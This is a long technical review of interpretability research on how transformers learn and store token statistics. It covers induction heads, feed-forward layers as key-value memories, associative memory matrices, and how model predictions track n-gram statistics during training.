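Elhage and colleagues returned to the eigenvalues they had used to detect copying in one-layer models. In an induction head, the matrix W should match tokens with themselves, and the OV circuit should raise the logits of the tokens it attends to. Positive eigenvalues are a sign of both. Every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their high composition scores, but answered that a large composition score gives no reason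 to expect positive eigenvalues. The bug in the score weakens this defence a little, because the mistaken score already favoured matching. But a matrix and its negative have the same norm, so the signs of the eigenvalues are still independent evidence.

V-composition might also have mattered. A second-layer head can copy what a first-layer head has already copied, and the two then behave like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. To test whether many such pairs mattered in total, they froze the attention patterns from an ordinary run and ran the model twice more:

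- The first of these runs added no head outputs to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. It saved what each head would have written.
- The second added the saved outputs, which allowed paths through one head but not through two.

The differences in loss between runs measure how much each kind of path contributes. Paths through two heads had only a small effect, so nearly all of the model's performance came from the direct path and from individual heads, especially those in the second layer. The test counts an induction head as a single head because the frozen attention patterns already include the previous-token head's influence on where the induction head attends. It therefore does not measure how much K-composition contributes.

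Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the circuit on its own two-layer models. Redwood's Adam Scherlis reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The test replaced heads' attention scores with idealised ones and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the difference. For the induction head, attention to the start token and to exact "A B … A" matches recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches of two consecutive tokens raised this to about 75 per cent.

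*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, also from Redwood, describes a stricter test. For every input to the induction heads that the simple account treats as irrelevant, the researchers substituted the corresponding input from another text. On tokens where induction is especially useful, replacing all of the heads' inputs this way raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. When the queries came only from the current token's embedding, the keys only from the previous-token head and the values only from the attended token's embedding, the model recovered just 35 per cent of that difference. The simple account fit the queries least well. Restricting only the queries recovered 51 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the keys and 90 per cent for the values.

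The researchers then let the queries and keys use the last three tokens and allowed for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. Recovery rose to 86 per cent, or 91 in a less specific version. So the original account has the right main parts, but real induction heads match on more than one token. That makes them closer to a mixture of in-context n-gram models of different lengths than to a bigram model. (This was no great surprise to the people who had proposed the circuit. When the researchers described the first experiment to some of them, their guesses at the result were roughly right.)

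### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. Others use the term for learning a task from a few examples in a prompt, which is narrower. Their hypothesis was that induction heads produce most of this improvement. They studied 34 transformers, including small ones with one to six layers, with and without feed-forward layers, and a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They offered six lines of evidence:

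| Evidence | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when in-context learning jumps | All sizes above one layer | Correlation |
| A changed architecture shifts the jump | One and two layers | Intervention in training |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Up to six layers | Ablation |
| Some induction heads translate or match abstract patterns | 13 billion parameters | Selected examples |
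| The known circuit ought to improve later predictions | Mainly small attention-only models | Mechanism |
| Large and small models give similar measurements | All sizes | Analogy |

Feed-forward layers make the weights much harder to interpret, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, which the paper calls prefix matching, and it must raise that token's logit. More than one circuit could meet this definition. There is evidence of another one in GPT-2, where an early head finds the position of a previous copy of the current token and the induction head uses Q-composition to attend to the position after it.

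"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats, equivalent to multiplying the correct token's probability by 1.5, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, also had a bump where it briefly became steeper. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

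As expected, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when it recurred in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An in-context bigram model would make the same mistake.

The timing suggests a link, but something else could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads along with other mechanisms. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one. The score settled at about 0.4 nats in models of every size, but the models may not all learn from context in the same way, because the larger ones gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not measure.

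Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a reason to count the many models as less than independent confirmation. They found that the number of training tokens before induction heads form depends on the batch size B (the number of texts per update) and the context length C, but not detectably on model size:

N ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

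For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If model size has little effect on the timing, similar timing in small and large models is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often bigrams repeated within the training texts. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and none formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. These results support the n-gram reading because they suggest that models learn induction when there are enough repeated bigrams to predict.

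To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the keys for the current and the previous token:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Training sets a separate α for each head, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The mixture serves the same function as the previous-token head. Unlike ordinary one-layer models, those with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models with smeared keys acquired it earlier than usual. The one-layer result is also evidence, at least for small models, against the idea that a general ability to combine layers causes the jump, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine. Barez and colleagues point out that changing when a circuit can form tests whether its formation causes a capability, whereas ablating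 the circuit in a trained model shows only that the model depends on it by then.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a two-layer model so simple that 19 numbers described its training. Three of them grew large and together formed an induction head. One controlled attention to the preceding item, one controlled the matching of that item with the query, and one controlled the output of the answer. The loss fell as they grew, and removing the other numbers did not slow the process.

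The strongest causal evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, each of which set one head's output to zero. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues kept the attention patterns from the intact model, so removing a previous-token head did not change where the induction heads attended. The ablations therefore measured the effect of the induction heads' output but did not test whether those heads need the previous-token head.

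Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. The score is a difference between two losses, and it goes up if removing a head hurts early predictions more than late ones. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction can make up for some of the lost predictions when there is enough earlier text to copy from.

Feed-forward layers make ablations harder to interpret. In an attention-only model with frozen patterns, zeroing a head removes only its own contribution to the logits. With feed-forward layers, it can also disrupt neurons that function normally only when they receive the head's usual output. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered the causal evidence strong for small attention-only models. For small models with feed-forward layers, they considered the evidence strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive that they are the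 main mechanism. They ran no ablations on the large models, so the evidence there was mainly correlational. In those models, other circuits that combine heads might form at the same time and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

Later papers report such ablations. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight or nine previous-token heads from three models reduced their accuracy on an induction test to almost zero, but accuracy was already below 5 per cent before the removal. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit from repeated text.

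### When similar tokens match

In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also matched tokens that were similar but not identical. They describe the rule for this fuzzy induction as "A* B* … A → B", where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. If "kitten purred" occurs earlier and the current token is "cat", a fuzzy head can attend to "purred" and promote it. An in-context bigram model has no count for "cat", so it can't predict what follows.

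When a text gave the same sentence in English, French and German, one such head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one, even where the word order differed. Its copying score was only 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. It did not always directly make the correct word more likely, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further.

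Another head worked on lines such as "April fish: 0" and "grey bird: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. After "January bird:", the head attended mainly to the label for "April fish", which is in the same category, rather than the one for "grey bird". An in-context trigram model would match "bird:" exactly and predict 2, the wrong label. On a range of similar problems, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on labels from the correct category, compared with about 25 per cent if its attention had been spread evenly over the earlier labels. Both heads also copied repeated random tokens, so they met the literal definition of an induction head.

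Olsson and colleagues proposed two explanations. The heads might carry out a general matching procedure, of which literal copying is a special case. Alternatively, they might always copy in the same way but receive more abstract inputs from earlier layers, which could represent an English word and its French translation by similar vectors. The researchers could not trace the circuits in a model that size, and they called the examples anecdotal. Without ablations, the attention patterns do not show how much the model's translations or category labels depended on these heads.

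Fuzzy induction weakens the simple n-gram reading because a fuzzy head shares evidence between similar contexts, which n-gram counts cannot do. The model learns in training which contexts count as similar, so its prediction draws on the training corpus as well as on statistics from the current text. Scherlis found some of this in Redwood's two-layer models, where the OV circuit also promoted words similar in meaning to the one it copied. A head that scores well on repeated random tokens can copy literally, but on ordinary text it may be matching something much broader than the last token.

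## Where token associations are stored: feed-forward layers and attention, 2021 to 2024

An induction head bases its prediction on earlier text in the context, but corpus statistics must be stored in the weights. In the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, these statistics could be stored only in the direct path or in the tables inside the attention heads. Ordinary transformers also have feed-forward layers, which usually hold about two-thirds of each block's parameters, so they are the obvious place to look for stored n-grams.

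### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. If x is the vector entering the layer, the layer computes:

m_i = ReLU(x · k_i)

output = Σ_i m_i v_i

The first matrix supplies the keys k_i and the second supplies the values v_i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A key and its value form one neuron. When x resembles the key, the neuron activates, and the layer adds the value to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. A neuron whose key matches "Barack" and whose value points towards the output vector of "Obama" would store one entry of a bigram table.

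Geva and colleagues studied what real keys match in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys from each layer and, for each of the 160 keys, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the examples.

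In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow, typically a shared last word. The top examples for one first-layer key all ended in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows. Deleting an example's last token changed a key's activation less in upper layers than in lower ones.

The keys in the lower layers therefore look much like the contexts in an n-gram table, but their values do not look like the matching next-token predictions. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embeddings to find the token it promoted most, then checked whether that token followed the example that most strongly activated the key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 upwards the agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, far above the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent, but most neurons still had no match. They suggested that the lower layers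 may produce output in a form that the output embeddings cannot decode directly.

Single neurons rarely determined a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 per cent of 4,000 test cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common function word such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases. Geva and colleagues suggested that individual neurons might "cache" very common patterns, which an n-gram table would predict best.

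These results don't show that the model uses these neurons as n-gram entries. The 25 examples that activate a neuron most strongly are weak evidence of what it does on the rest of a corpus of over 100 million tokens. A neuron for plural nouns or sports vocabulary might also respond most strongly to "substitutes". The study also measured activations and examined weights, but did not remove neurons to see which predictions got worse.

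### Neurons that respond to one word

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used a stricter test in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so each neuron's activation is either exactly zero (off) or positive (on). They counted a neuron as a token detector if it switched on at least 95 per cent of the times one of up to five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations. The test uses every activation on a sample of more than 5 million tokens, which avoids the problem of looking only at top examples.

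The largest model had 5,351 such detectors, all in the lower half of its layers. Most responded to variants of a single word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below did not.

Voita and colleagues also found trigram detectors, using the same thresholds but allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Attention heads must bring in the two earlier tokens before a neuron can detect a trigram. The number of trigrams these detectors covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

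The detectors' values often promoted plausible next tokens, as a stored bigram should. One "weather" neuron promoted "patterns" and "conditions", and a "school" neuron promoted "district". More surprisingly, the values of over 80 per cent of the detectors also lowered the scores of the tokens that triggered them, such as "weather" for the "weather" neuron. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing the current token to make room for the next one. There may also be a simpler reason. OPT ties its input and output embeddings, which makes the direct path favour repeating the current token, and these neurons would cancel that effect.

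The detectors make up only about 0.2 per cent of the 66-billion-parameter model's roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. Whatever else the model stores about token pairs is probably spread across neurons that fail the test. In some layers, more than 70 per cent of the neurons never activated on a sample of 20 million tokens.

The pattern also depends on the model's architecture. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which rescales its vectors after each block instead of before, had no such dead neurons and did not show comparable specialisation. In every model, some neurons responded to position in the text regardless of the words there. Their values did not seem to encode meaningful predictions, and Voita and colleagues took these neurons as evidence that feed-forward layers do more than match patterns to next tokens.

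### A matrix as a list of pairs

A layer does not need a separate neuron for each association. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, described how a single matrix can store many token pairs on top of one another. Each pair contributes an outer product, the matrix obtained by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another:

W = Σ α_ij u_j e_iᵀ

Here e_i is the input vector of token i, u_j is the output vector of token j, and α_ij is the strength of the association.

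Take two dimensions and two pairs, "Barack Obama" with strength 3 and "San Francisco" with strength 2. Let the input vectors be (0.6, 0.8) for "Barack" and (0.8, −0.6) for "San", and the output vectors (1, 0) for "Obama" and (0, 1) for "Francisco". The two outer products add up to:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Row 2 | 1.6 | −1.2 |

Multiplying this matrix by the vector for "Barack" gives (1.08 + 1.92, 0.96 − 0.96) = (3, 0), so "Obama" gets a score of 3 and "Francisco" gets 0. Multiplying it by the vector for "San" gives (0, 2), so "Obama" gets 0 and "Francisco" gets 2. The products separate the two pairs even though no entry of the matrix obviously belongs to either one.

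The lookup is exact because the two input vectors are at right angles, so their dot product is zero. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can all be at right angles to each other, but random vectors come close, with dot products of about 1/√d, or 0.09 in 128 dimensions. If the vectors for "Barack" and "San" had a dot product of 0.09, looking up "Barack" would also give "Francisco" a score of about 0.18. With thousands of stored pairs these errors accumulate, which is one way the interference weights described earlier can arise.

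Bietti and colleagues showed that training produces matrices of this form. If the embeddings stay fixed and a matrix W maps the current token to a prediction, one step of gradient descent changes each strength by:

Δα_ij = η P(i) [P(j | i) − P̂(j | i)]

η is the learning rate, P(i) is how often token i occurs, P(j | i) is the true bigram probability and P̂(j | i) is the model's current estimate. As with the logits of the zero-layer model, the changes stop when the predictions match the bigram table. Common tokens learn fastest. (Work of 2026 extends this kind of calculation to derive a transformer's early weights from corpus statistics.)

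One matrix cannot store a trigram this way, because the contributions of the two input tokens add up. A neuron with a ReLU can respond specifically to the pair. If each token adds 1 to the neuron's input and the neuron has a bias of -1, it activates only when both tokens are present.

### Global bigrams are learned before induction

Bietti and colleagues built sequences of 256 characters to study how a transformer learns both kinds of statistics. Most characters followed bigram frequencies from a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters. A few trigger characters each had a partner that always came next within a sequence but could change between sequences. For example, "b" might follow every "a" in one sequence, and "s" might follow every "a" in the next. The model therefore had to store the global bigrams in its weights but could learn the partners only from the sequence itself.

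A two-layer transformer predicted the partners with over 99 per cent accuracy after their first appearance when the triggers were always the same characters, and 95 per cent when the triggers also varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent. The two-layer model had learned a previous-token head and an induction head.

Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model until each matrix had one identifiable function. They froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and used a single matrix, W_F, as the feed-forward layer. In the ideal solution, W_F would store each token pair with a strength equal to the logarithm of its global bigram probability. They compared the predictions of W_F alone with the true bigram table throughout training, and the gap closed early, while the induction head took longer to form.

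The delay has to do with the order in which the parts of the head can learn. The output matrix, which turns an attended token into a prediction of that token, has to learn first, because attending to the right token does not improve predictions until the head can use that token. When the researchers froze the output matrix, the attention matrices learned nothing. After the output matrix, the second layer learned to match triggers, which made it easier for the first layer to learn to attend to the previous token. Learning W_F does not depend on a sequence like this.

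Later in training, W_F and the head's output matrix drifted slightly from the ideal solution. Bietti and colleagues suspected that W_F had begun to use the induction head's output to detect whether the current character was a trigger.

The set-up partly favours the neat result. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, the direct path stores bigrams, but here it could not because the embeddings were frozen at random values. Few parts of the model other than W_F could store the global bigram table.

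### Adding stored and in-context predictions

In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2024) wrote the feed-forward matrix W_F as an explicit table with one neuron per token. Each neuron's key is its token's input vector, and its value is the sum of all output vectors, each weighted by the log-probability that its token follows the neuron's token. An induction head in the same model adds its output to that of W_F in the logits.

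Suppose the table gives "Potter" a probability of 0.6 after "Harry" and "Baker" a probability of 0.001. Their stored scores are −0.5 and −6.9. The induction head in the earlier example added 4.9 to "Baker", which would leave it 1.5 behind and "Potter" about 4.5 times as likely. The head would need to add more than 6.4 to make "Baker" more likely than "Potter". Wang and Sato likewise found that in their basic construction, the context rarely overrode the table unless they strengthened the head.

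For pairs that never occurred in training, they replaced zero with a small constant, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no induction head could offset. This is smoothing again, used here so that the context can override the corpus statistics.

Wang and Sato observe that stored knowledge in this model can only suppress tokens, not promote them, because log-probabilities are never positive. This depends on an arbitrary choice of offset, since adding the same constant to every logit would make many of the scores positive without changing the predictions. Their result about position is more substantive. If a model gives every position its own vector, the previous-token head must store a separate pair for each position, and the pairs for later positions receive weaker training signals. In experiments by Bietti and colleagues, the model learned the first 64 positions much faster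 than later ones. Encoding relative distance lets the head store a single "one back" association and use it at every position.

### Recall with a noise token

In the task that Bietti and colleagues designed, a trigger had one correct successor in each sequence. Ordinary text often allows several plausible successors. After "John gave a book to", the name of someone mentioned earlier is a good guess, but so is "the", which often follows "to" whatever the context. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, added this conflict to the task. They use "distributional association" for a prediction that depends only on the last token and "in-context reasoning" for one that depends on several tokens of the context, although the reasoning in this task is only copying.

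They used one fixed trigger and added a 66th token, the noise token, to the vocabulary. In each sequence the trigger had a randomly chosen partner. Every time the trigger appeared, the noise token followed it with probability α, and the partner otherwise. The sequence ended with the trigger, and the model had to predict what came next. With α = 0.5, the best possible prediction gives the noise token and the partner a probability of 0.5 each.

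They trained a two-layer transformer, with a vector width of 256 and a ReLU feed-forward layer after each attention layer, and it learned to do this. When they then removed the second feed-forward layer, the model assigned the partner a probability of about 0.98 and the noise token almost none, even though the noise token had followed the trigger half the time in training.

The attention patterns fit this result. The induction head attended to earlier occurrences of the trigger's partner and skipped the noise tokens, although both came straight after the trigger. To test whether the head had learned this, Chen and colleagues first trained a model without noise. Its head attended to whatever followed the trigger. After further training with noise, the head attended only to the partner. So attention supplied the in-context prediction, and the second feed-forward layer added the noise token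 to it.

The timing was similar to that of the global bigrams. Within about five training steps the model was predicting the noise token almost every time, and it learned to find the partner later. Until then, noise was by far the best guess, with a probability of 0.5 compared with less than 0.01 for each of the other 65 tokens.

Which layer holds the association depends on the architecture. When both feed-forward layers used ReLU, removing the first one made the model predict noise with high probability. When the first layer used ReLU and the second was linear, removing either helped, and removing the first helped more. The experiment therefore supports a claim about feed-forward layers as a type but provides little evidence about depth.

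### Why the feed-forward layer learns the noise first

Chen and colleagues explain the division by looking at the first training step in a simpler model, which has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward matrix side by side. Each position already carries a record of the previous token. All the trainable weights start at zero, so the model assigns each of the 66 tokens a probability of 1/66, or about 0.015.

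Every training sequence ends with the trigger, so the feed-forward matrix always receives the same vector. Under the update rule above, the association from the trigger to the noise token gets a push of 0.5 − 0.015 = 0.485. The push towards each of the 65 ordinary tokens is 0.5/65 − 0.015, which is slightly negative. This difference is clear even in a small sample of sequences.

Attention starts out uniform, so its value matrix receives the average of all the positions. Any given token makes up only about 1/65 of that average if tokens are equally common, as the theory assumes. The push on the association between that token and the noise token is therefore only about 0.5/65, or 0.008. It is also less reliable, because the make-up of the average varies from sequence to sequence. For a vocabulary of N tokens, Chen and colleagues proved that one step raises the noise token's lead over the other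 tokens by about:

feed-forward: η_F α

attention: η_V α/N

η_F and η_V are the two learning rates. The feed-forward matrix can learn the association from a number of sequences that grows only logarithmically with N. The value matrix needs on the order of N sequences, and a learning rate about N times higher, to do the same.

The matrix that decides where the head attends cannot change in the first step, because the value matrix is still zero and so the head's output is zero wherever it attends. By the time attention can learn, the feed-forward layer already accounts for much of the noise, and mostly the partner remains to be learned. Chen and colleagues showed that the next update favours positions just after a trigger, especially those that hold the partner.

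However, their derivation of why attention avoids the noise token assumes that this token is rarer in the sequence overall than the other tokens, and they say the result would reverse if it were more common. In English, "the" is the most common word. The argument about speed does not depend on this assumption, but the explanation of what attention learns afterwards cannot carry over to ordinary text as it stands.

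A single step also does not show where training ends up. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, followed a similar one-layer model to the end of training. They proved that its loss approaches the lowest possible value, with the feed-forward layer predicting the noise token and attention predicting the partner. For the proof, they fixed the form of the matrices in advance as associative memories and let training adjust only the strengths. In a case without noise, they found that ordinary gradient descent, free to choose the whole attention matrix, reached a different solution, whose cosine similarity to the assumed one was only 0.58. So the proof shows that this division between the feed-forward layer and attention is stable in an idealised network, but not that training must find it.

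### Without feed-forward layers

Attention-only models also learn the noise association, so it can be stored outside the feed-forward layers. Chen and colleagues traced it to a small part of the value matrix. The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered from largest to smallest. The number of non-zero products is the matrix's rank, and truncating the rank means keeping the largest products and discarding the rest.

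They analysed a single matrix that receives the token an attention head has retrieved and predicts either that token or noise. Suppose there are two ordinary tokens, A and B, and α is 0.3. When the head has retrieved A, the matrix might produce these logits:

| Input A | A | B | Noise | Probability of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 2.00 | −3.15 | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| After truncation to rank 1 | 2.58 | −2.58 | 0 | 0.07 |

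For input B, the scores of A and B swap and the score for noise stays the same. The matrix has rank 2. One outer product holds the difference between the two inputs, and the other holds what they have in common, which is mainly the noise token. Training keeps pushing the wrong ordinary token towards a probability of zero, whereas the noise token only has to stay at 0.3, so the difference is the larger product and truncation removes the noise.

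Chen and colleagues proved this for two tokens and values of α between 0.2 and 0.4. The full matrix ends up predicting noise with probability α, while the truncated matrix's probability of predicting noise shrinks towards zero as training continues. With more tokens, the noise still occupies a single outer product.

In the trained transformer, a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, keeping the top 5 per cent of the rank of an output matrix in the first attention layer improved the correct predictions only a little, and keeping 1 per cent ruined them. The association may well be stored there, but it is much harder to separate from everything else than when a feed-forward layer stores it.

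### Truncating Pythia

To test the idea on real language models, Chen and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. They truncated feed-forward matrices with LASER, a method from 2023 whose inventors had found that it could improve models' answers to reasoning questions. In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, they kept 1.25 per cent of the rank of the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", the model's five likeliest next tokens changed as follows:

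| Next token | Full model | Truncated model |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

"The" was an acceptable next word, since the full model went on to write that Madrid is located in the north of Spain. But the truncation moved probability from the two words that commonly follow "in" to words that depend on "Madrid".

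Chen and colleagues count "Spain" as an in-context prediction because it requires more than the last token, but it also requires a stored fact, and other researchers have located such facts in feed-forward layers too. A better parallel to the noise task is a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is a name the model can copy. In a snapshot from training step 14,000, truncating the 11th feed-forward layer raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 on 100 such sentences.

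The order of learning was the same as in the small model. Pythia-1B predicted "the" in these sentences from about the tenth training step and began to favour the correct name only after about 2,000 steps. "The" became one of the top predictions after 30 different prepositions at about the same point as it did here, so the pattern was not limited to "to".

These results show that the discarded part of one late matrix favoured "the" in these prompts. A stored bigram would explain them, but so would a component that raised the probability of common words in general. Chen and colleagues also searched for the layer, matrix and amount of truncation that worked best on each task, which makes a favourable result more likely.

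Harder questions gave mixed results. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in words, and "shots" are worked examples placed in the prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers, before and after truncation:

| Model | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
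| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation improved all three models' scores with one or two examples and lowered them with four or eight, but only Phi-3's gain with one example was large. Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may remove spurious associations. If so, more examples might suppress the same associations on their own, so truncation would only damage the rest of the matrix. The scores alone are not enough to confirm either explanation.

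### Later tests of the division of labour

Studies of larger models find a less sharp boundary. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) compared activity during factual recall and multi-step reasoning in a 28-layer model. It found that 74 per cent of attention heads and about a third of feed-forward neurons were significantly more active in one task than in the other. Some heads and neurons favoured recall and others favoured reasoning, and recall was concentrated in the early layers. Activity is weak evidence of where a model stores information, since a head that fetches the subject of a question will also be active during recall. Still, the result counts against assigning all recall to feed-forward layers and all reasoning to attention.

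In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) tested where a model stores memorised sequences by combining weights from two points in its training. They trained one-layer transformers on random sequences of 100 bits, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. By the end, the model had learned the new set and forgotten the old. They then restored the feed-forward weights from just before the switch and kept the final attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance.

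This is better evidence than a correlation, because the old feed-forward weights must have carried information about particular sequences. But recovery was only partial, so the stored memories also depended partly on the attention weights they had been trained with.

In these models, attention gathered enough of the earlier bits to tell sequences apart, and the feed-forward layer stored the equivalent of an n-gram table, which maps that context to the next bit. Nguyen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading. The classifiers identified the sequence more than 80 per cent of the time from the output of attention, but well under half the time from the output of the feed-forward layer. When the researchers set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences.

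## How closely whole models' predictions follow n-gram statistics, 2022 to 2026

A transformer can store token associations in its weights and still override them before its final output. Some researchers have therefore compared whole models' predictions with n-gram counts from the training data, to find out how much n-gram-like behaviour there is to explain.

### Word frequencies first, then longer n-grams

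In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen tracked the training of two transformers (GPT-2 and BERT) and two LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. At each checkpoint they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and a table of n-gram probabilities. The divergence is the extra surprisal per token, in bits, that the model would have if tokens followed the table.

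During training, all four models' predictions moved towards unigram probabilities, even where this made a prediction worse, and then moved away from them. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly, which gives every word a surprisal of about 14.9 bits. The surprisal of "lollipop", for example, rose above that level early in training because the word is much rarer than the average token.

A model that gets better at prediction will tend to move closer to any table that is partly right, which would explain why the models approached the unigram table but not why they later moved away from it. Approaching the unigram table also brings a model closer to the bigram table. If the models had learned only token frequencies, however, their divergence from the bigram table would have settled near 3.86 bits, the average divergence between the two tables for models that read from left to right.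 Instead, it kept falling after the models had begun to move away from the unigram table, reached a minimum and rose again.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from five random starting points and correlated the models' surprisals on a million unseen tokens with those of n-gram models. The correlation with unigrams peaked around step 1,000, after 33 million training tokens. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams then peaked in that order.

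The models' generated text changed accordingly. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of their output was "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of their completions contained "of the first". By step 10,000 they mostly produced coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

At the end of training, token frequency still explained 27 per cent of the variation in surprisal between tokens, and adding 5-gram probabilities raised this to 59 per cent. Likely n-grams were also less prone to "forgetting", where a token's surprisal falls and later rises again. Chang and colleagues describe training as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of the less likely continuations. They warn that a model can give a token the same surprisal at two points in training for different reasons, for example because the token is common at the first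 point and because it fits the sentence at the second.

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) found a looser match using 67 grammar tests, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. The researchers correlated a small GPT-2's scores on the 67 tests with those of simpler models. At first, GPT-2 was most similar to transformers that ignored word order. Later it became more similar to n-gram models, especially bigram models, before that similarity also declined.

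These grammar scores are a crude measure. A unigram model, which encodes no grammar, got 7 of the tests completely right and 8 completely wrong because it gives higher probability to sentences with more common words. Comparing models with equal average scores was more informative. Two neural networks were most alike when their averages matched, even if their designs differed. This did not hold for a 5-gram model and GPT-2, so models with the same average score can make different mistakes.

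### The same order without attention

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, repeated the comparison on 1,418 checkpoints. They included the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two sizes of GPT-2. They also trained 18 models, six each with Pythia's transformer architecture, RWKV (a modern recurrent network) and Mamba (which carries information forward in a running state). RWKV and Mamba lack the attention heads described in earlier sections.

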